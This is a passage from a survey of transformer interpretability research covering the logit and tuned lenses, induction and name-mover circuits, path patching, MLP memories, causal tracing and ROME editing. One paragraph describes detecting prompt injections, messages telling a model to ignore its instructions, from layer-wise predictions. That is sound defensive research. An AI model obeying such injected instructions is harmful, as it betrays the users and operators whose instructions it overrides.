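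The underlying problem is that layers don't all use the same coordinates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that suits later computation.

For example, suppose that layer 2 of the toy model stores its prediction with the two coordinates swapped, so that the stream is (7, 1) when the model is about to predict "bank". Layer 3 then swaps them back by adding (−6, 6) to give (1, 7). The model still predicts "bank" with 57% probability, but the logit lens at layer 2 gives 57% to "and", the model's least likely token.

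Belrose and colleagues called such changes representational drift and measured them in Pythia 12B, the largest of a series of models built for research. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They then compared pairs of layers with a cosine similarity between the two matrices:

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle A, B \rangle_F}{\lVert A \rVert_F\,\lVert B \rVert_F}$$

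Here $\langle A, B \rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. At first, two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity declined steadily as the layers being compared got farther apart. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one whose format the unembedding has to fit.

The logit lens is also biased. On average over a large body of text, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model's output does, and others far less. If $\bar{p}(v)$ is the average probability of token $v$ in the output and $\bar{q}_\ell(v)$ is its average in the lens at layer $\ell$, the bias is $D_{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \bar{q}_\ell)$. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave a typical output token about a sixteenth to a thirty-second of its average probability in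 the output. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M relative to Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

Bias makes the sequence of guesses misleading. If the lens gives commas too low a probability at layer 10 in every text, that probability will rise between layer 10 and the end whatever the text contains. We therefore can't treat the rise as the model responding to evidence. Belrose and colleagues compared this to a forecaster whose opinions always shift in the same direction, so that anyone who knew the direction could win bets against the forecaster.

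### The tuned lens

To correct these problems, Belrose and colleagues inserted one learned map per layer before the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They called the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ the translator for layer $\ell$. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, it would be

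$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (7, 1) into (1, 7) and restores "bank". The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what later layers add on average. The logit lens sets this contribution to zero, although a model may rely on it as a constant.

The language model stays frozen while the translators learn to match its final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

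Translators are trained to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, not the token that actually came next. Belrose and colleagues chose this target to address Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe can learn the task itself. Learning to predict text better than the model does would not reduce a translator's training loss.

Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. Training all the translators for one model took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The method keeps the model's unembedding, unlike Alain and Bengio's probes, which used a new classifier at every layer. For the largest GPT-2, a translator matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have 80 million. Training a new unembedding took longer and often gave worse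 predictions.

Belrose and colleagues judged the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a distribution gives the true next token. Lower is better, and a model that guesses evenly among $k$ tokens has a perplexity of $k$. In the Pythia models and the related GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the layers, and its results varied less between models. It also gave plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and was much less biased than the logit lens.

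A further experiment supports the idea that drift was the problem. Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to the activations of another. Between neighbouring layers, this reduced accuracy only slightly. The drop in accuracy tended to be larger for layers with less similar covariance matrices, and its rank correlation with similarity was −0.78.

Translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, their predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data there was no significant difference.

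### What the guesses are good for

When a prompt includes worked examples with wrong answers, a model tends to copy the errors. Other researchers had used the logit lens to show that, in these cases, the model's guesses at earlier layers are often more accurate than its final output. Belrose and colleagues reproduced this with the tuned lens on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is too unreliable. On a test of sentence relations, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

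They also used the guesses to detect prompt injections, which are messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They fed the probabilities of the candidate answers at every layer of Pythia 12B into standard outlier-detection software. On five of nine tasks, this separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly. A simpler method, which measures how unusual the activation at the middle layer is, did just as well on those five tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine.

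A third use was to estimate how hard a question is for a model by counting the layers before its top guess stops changing. Questions that Pythia 12B had learned late in training generally needed more layers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks, and the tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of them.

### Testing whether the lens and the model use the same features

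A translator could still achieve low perplexity by using features that the model ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the lens's output and removed them from the model.

They removed a direction $v$ by setting the activation's component along it to its average over the dataset. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model, is the average change in the output:

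$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h \text{ with } v \text{ removed})\big)\right]$$

In a procedure that Belrose and colleagues called causal basis extraction, an optimiser finds the direction with the largest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M's 24 layers, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens a lot and the model only a little, as we'd expect some to if the translator had exploited irrelevant features. The model was more sensitive than the lens. Even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the lens probably misses some of what later layers use.

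A direction could have a large influence on both the lens and the model while pushing their predictions towards different tokens. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the part of the activation along those directions with the same part from another text. They compared the change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's, using a cosine similarity weighted towards likely tokens. The changes agreed more closely in later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

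Together, the tests show that the tuned lens depends largely on features that also affect the model's output, but not that the model has already selected the token the lens ranks first.

### Do layers refine a guess?

Both lenses suggest that a transformer makes a rough prediction early and corrects it layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues called this iterative inference and supported the idea with an argument other researchers had developed for image networks.

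Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss if the output step were applied directly to $h$, and let $F_j(h_j)$ be what the next layer adds to $h_j$. To a first approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

When a layer's update points against the gradient, its term in the sum is negative and the update lowers the loss. Training should therefore push every layer to improve the current guess a little. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer.

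The similarities were also small, never beyond 0.05 in size. A cosine of 0.05 is far larger than chance would produce in a space of over eight million dimensions, but it means that only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The result fits the idea that layers refine a prediction, but the updates could also be doing much other work that is useful only in later layers or at later tokens.

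In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to describe the guesses in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these first guesses. Gupta and colleagues concluded that early layers default to frequent tokens because they have little context to work with.

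They also found that easy tokens need fewer layers. Punctuation and words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking earlier than nouns and verbs. In an answer such as "New York City", the first token took more layers than the other two.

On multiple-choice questions, the four option letters rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking within roughly the first half of the model, and the later layers determined which one ranked first. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without the lens, using activation patching. They copied the activation at the answer position from a question asking whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened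 close to the layer where all the valid options first reached the top of the lens's ranking.

### When the lens gives the answer too early

The evidence for frequency-based guesses in the first layers is weaker than the evidence for this two-stage pattern, because of how the tuned lens works at that depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, analyzed the translators for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity, and when they removed $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens.

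All of its advantage at those depths therefore came from a vector that is the same for every text. Such a vector would favour frequent tokens whatever the model was doing. Gupta and colleagues studied other models and report that their own checks on the lens support their interpretation. Still, a top guess of "the" at layer 1 may reflect the translator more than the model.

A related problem affects the middle layers. The training loss rewards a translator for using anything that helps predict the final output, including clues to an answer the model hasn't computed yet. In the original toy model, suppose layer 3 adds about (−1, 5) in most texts. Training could then set $b_2$ close to (−1, 5). At layer 2, the tuned lens would turn (2, 2) into (1, 7) and show "bank", while the logit lens shows "water". "Bank" is the better forecast of the output, but anyone using the tuned lens to find out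 what the stream held at layer 2 would miss "water".

Gurnee and colleagues found this in practice. One of their prompts required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the depth it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

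They then assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered these concepts less reliably than the logit lens, and on two of the sets it recovered almost none. The tuned lens is built to predict the next token, which in those two sets was a full stop or a line break at the position they examined. It was still the best of the lenses at every depth when measured by agreement with the model's output, which is what it was trained on.

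The causal tests from 2023 don't rule out this behaviour. If an activation indicates that the question is about a colour, removing that information will change both the model's answer and the lens's guess, even if the model has not yet computed "red". The two effects can therefore be highly correlated even when the lens produces an answer before the model does.

Barez and colleagues regard both lenses mainly as decoding tools, with little use for changing what a model does. Belrose and colleagues did use them to choose edits that made models less toxic. The tuned lens worked better than the logit lens on OPT 125M and equally well on the other models they tried. But when Gurnee and colleagues tried to change a model's answer by swapping one intermediate concept for another, directions from either lens succeeded much less often than those from their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned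 lens's trained translator with an average of the model's derivatives.

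## 2021–2022: circuits of attention heads

A lens or a probe can show that information is present at some layer, but not which components put it there or which ones use it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic began tracing computations through individual attention heads. They multiplied out the weights to study what each component contributes to the logits, whereas the logit lens translates the whole residual stream at once. The next year, a group at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, traced a computation from the names in a sentence to the predicted word.

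### What a head attends to and what it copies

The weights affect where a head attends only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and what it copies only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. With these products, we can write the logits of a model with one attention layer and no MLPs as a sum over separate paths from input to output. Let $u_t$ be a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the token at position $t$. Ignoring normalisation and position vectors,

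$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E u_t + \sum_h \sum_{t' \le t} A^h_{t,t'}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, u_{t'}$$

The term before the sum depends only on the current token. Each term in the sum describes a path from a token that one head attends to, through that head, to the output.

For every pair of tokens, the matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ gives how much attending to the first changes the logit of the second. The matrix $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared this to understanding a large database, where it is clear how the algorithm works but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

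The tables explain some odd mistakes. A head that attends to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The information it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current word, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### The induction circuit

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, meaning they raised the probability of tokens they attended to. But they could only copy tokens that seemed likely to follow the current one in general, regardless of what had followed it earlier in the text.

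Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. To predict "Dursley" by copying, a head at the second "Mrs" has to find the word that came after the first. In a one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" holds no information about the word before it, so no head can do this. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models use a pair of heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends one position back and adds information about "Mrs" to the stream there.
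2. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Mrs" produces a query that matches keys marked with "Mrs" as the preceding word. It therefore attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position in a form that raises its logit.

The same two heads complete any sequence A B … A with B, even if A and B never appeared together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also fit this explanation. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head, the matrices for both the matching and copying steps did.

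Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). They first reported that their two-layer model used only K-composition from a single head, but a bug had distorted the measurement. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

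### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to predict tokens better when it has more preceding text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They classed a head as an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit.

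In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. As we'd expect if they were responsible, predictions improved for repeated phrases and got worse where a text broke the pattern. For example, in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

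Something else that develops at the same time could still be responsible. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. They mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

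Their strongest evidence comes from ablation experiments, in which removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. They considered the same test only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and did not run it on their largest models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests mainly on correlations.

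Some heads in a 40-layer model passed the induction test and also matched more abstract patterns. When a text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task.

The loss-based score doesn't isolate the ability to learn a task from a few examples, which may also depend on heads other than induction heads. *Function vectors* are head outputs that represent the task in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that the heads producing them are distinct from induction heads, though the two are correlated.

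### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification and measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

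Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. They numbered layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the 12 layers.

| Class | Heads | Depth | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 8–33% | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 25–42% | Mark "went" with the word before it, "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 50–58% | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
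| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 67–75% | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn later heads away from the first |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 83–92% | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 92–100% | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 83–100% | Contribute more when the name-movers are missing |

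Here, later heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John". This is unexpected because simple induction would predict "went" after the second "John".

Wang and colleagues showed this by changing the position and name information that the S-inhibition heads pass on. The logit difference was roughly $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Likewise, $n$ is 1 if the name information is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is unrelated. With both reversed, the difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

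### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets the change spread through all later layers, so we can't tell whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To test whether head 8.6 affects the query of name-mover 9.9, for example, they would:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
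2. Run the original sentence again with the output of 8.6 taken from the altered copy. Hold every other attention head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and normalisation.
3. Save the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only that query, and let everything after it run normally.

The resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how much the connection matters.

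The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct paths from each head to the final residual stream revealed the name-movers and negative name-movers. Patching paths to the name-movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching paths to those heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads. Finally, patching paths to the induction heads' keys revealed the previous-token heads.

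They also tested whether name-movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name after the first layer and multiplied it by a head's $W_{OV}$ and then by the unembedding. For name-movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Backup heads and missing parts

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the MLPs unchanged. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

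This figure doesn't show whether the circuit is complete. A simpler version with 13 heads and no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, within about 0.1. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads compensated, including 10.7, which normally lowers the logit of "Mary" but now raised it. The researchers suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

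They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same set of heads, $K$, from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what was missing.

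The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing a single MLP usually had little effect, but removing all those after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured "John".

Knowledge of the circuit helped predict a failure. Because the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", a second mention of "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. After the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the wrong name scored higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. These results support the claim that the model detects duplicate names, although Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

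### What the circuits suggest about depth

In the name task, heads in roughly the first 60% of the model detect the repeated name. Heads at about two-thirds to three-quarters of the depth move the result to the last position, and only heads in the last quarter write a name to the output. A lens applied at "to" in the middle layers could easily miss these earlier steps, because a ranking of tokens cannot express the position of the first "John".

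A head can only use what earlier layers have written, so the chain from previous-token head to induction head to S-inhibition head to name-mover needs at least four layers. The architecture fixes the order of these steps but not their depth. In the 40-layer model that Olsson and colleagues examined, the translation head was in layer 7 and a head that copied text literally was in layer 21, even though both met the definition of an induction head. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which support more abstract pattern completion, in intermediate layers.

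Generalising from one model to the next is also risky. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own criteria can single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 different subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each, they could assign logic gates to the neurons in about 536 consistent ways on average.

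Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. Researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose states responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and the search found 159 possible ways in total to map their variables to neurons.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn up to four gates at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so we can't extrapolate from these opposing trends.

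The circuit test was also fairly lenient. Like Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, it required a subnetwork to give the right answers on its own, but it did not compare the subnetwork with the full network under further ablations. Méloux and colleagues suggested stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for leaving components out. They also considered the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. That seems reasonable for finding sentences that confuse GPT-2, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two algorithms the model runs.

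Studies of real language models disagree about how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different components but were functionally interchangeable, which suggests they were different samples of the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the circuits were not interchangeable. Both results could be right, since the studies varied different things. The second is more troubling for published circuits, because another careful researcher might have found one that works differently.

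Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Newer methods such as attribution graphs build circuits from sparse features, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether those circuits are closer to unique.

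## 2020–2024: where factual recall happens

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot predict the right name without them. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer's layers. From 2020, researchers looked in the MLPs for the facts a model learns in training, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

### MLPs as memories

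We can write an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i + b_2, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_{1,i})$$

Here $k_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is the matching column of $W_2$. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues called these vectors keys and values, which are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. They proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

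They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to passages about TV shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated up to layer 9, and shared topics became more common from layer 10.

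The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with activations, and compared its top token with the token that followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched through layer 10, and in higher layers the match rate rose to only 3.5%. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values didn't predict the token. Single memories also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any one value.

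Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) argued in a sequel, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, that a value promotes a group of related tokens. If we ignore normalisation, adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream changes the logit of token $w$ by $m_i\, u_w \cdot v_i$, where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for $w$. In the toy model used earlier for the logit lens, a value of (−1, 5) with a coefficient of 1 adds −2 to the logit of "and", 6 to that of "water" and 10 to that of "bank".

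One value vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could connect 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later compared these vectors with the features that sparse autoencoders find and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

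The 2020 study had conjectured that MLPs suppress the current top token, but the follow-up found little sign of this. A few values strongly promoted the tokens that rose to first place and stayed there, while tokens that lost first place got scores that averaged close to zero. They lost it mainly because other tokens overtook them. The researchers also strengthened ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, although perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

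### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" drops.
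3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one position and one layer, and let everything after it run normally. Do this for every position and layer.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability it recovers, and the total effect is the probability that the noise removed:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}), \qquad \text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

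Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model that nostalgebraist had examined with the logit lens. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token recovered the most at layer 15, about a third of the way up, where it regained 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Activations at the prompt's last token also had large effects in late layers, which is unsurprising because the answer has to be there by then.

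To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored only one kind of output at a time. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so the paper restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

They also restored an activation while keeping the later MLPs at that position fixed to their noisy outputs. In this setup, restoring the lowest layers had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the MLPs in between add something the answer depends on. The subject's last token was not always decisive. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi".

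Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recognise a subject and write facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test this, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering $W_2$ in a single MLP. ROME treats $W_2$ as a table that maps keys to values, but here a key is the whole vector of neuron activations, $k = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

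1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over a set of short texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, with as little squared error as possible on the pairs it already stores:

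$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how neuron activations vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts to edit into a model. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, for which it is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the three.

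| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| MEND, a trained network that predicts weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

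On GPT-J, a 28-layer model, ROME scored 91.5. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Each edit works in only one direction, so a prompt that asks for Seattle's landmark needs a separate edit. Human readers also found text from models edited with ROME slightly less fluent than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning.

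Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around the 18th layer, within the range causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the model stores facts there.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on average across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

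They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that there was little variation to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the maximum possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for paraphrases and similar subjects. Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it, with four editing methods. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

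This undermines the use of ROME as evidence about where facts are stored, since an edit that succeeds at nearly every layer doesn't show which layer held the original fact. ROME may be this flexible because its second step searches for whatever output produces "Paris", and a strong enough output can override what other layers contribute. Tracing a fact before editing it is also not worth the trouble, since editing a fixed early-to-middle layer works better.

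The tracing results still hold. Restoring an activation shows that it carries information the answer depends on, although other layers may have written that information. Hase and colleagues say that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Tracing may not give a fact a stable location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Moir* (2026) reports that the average peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

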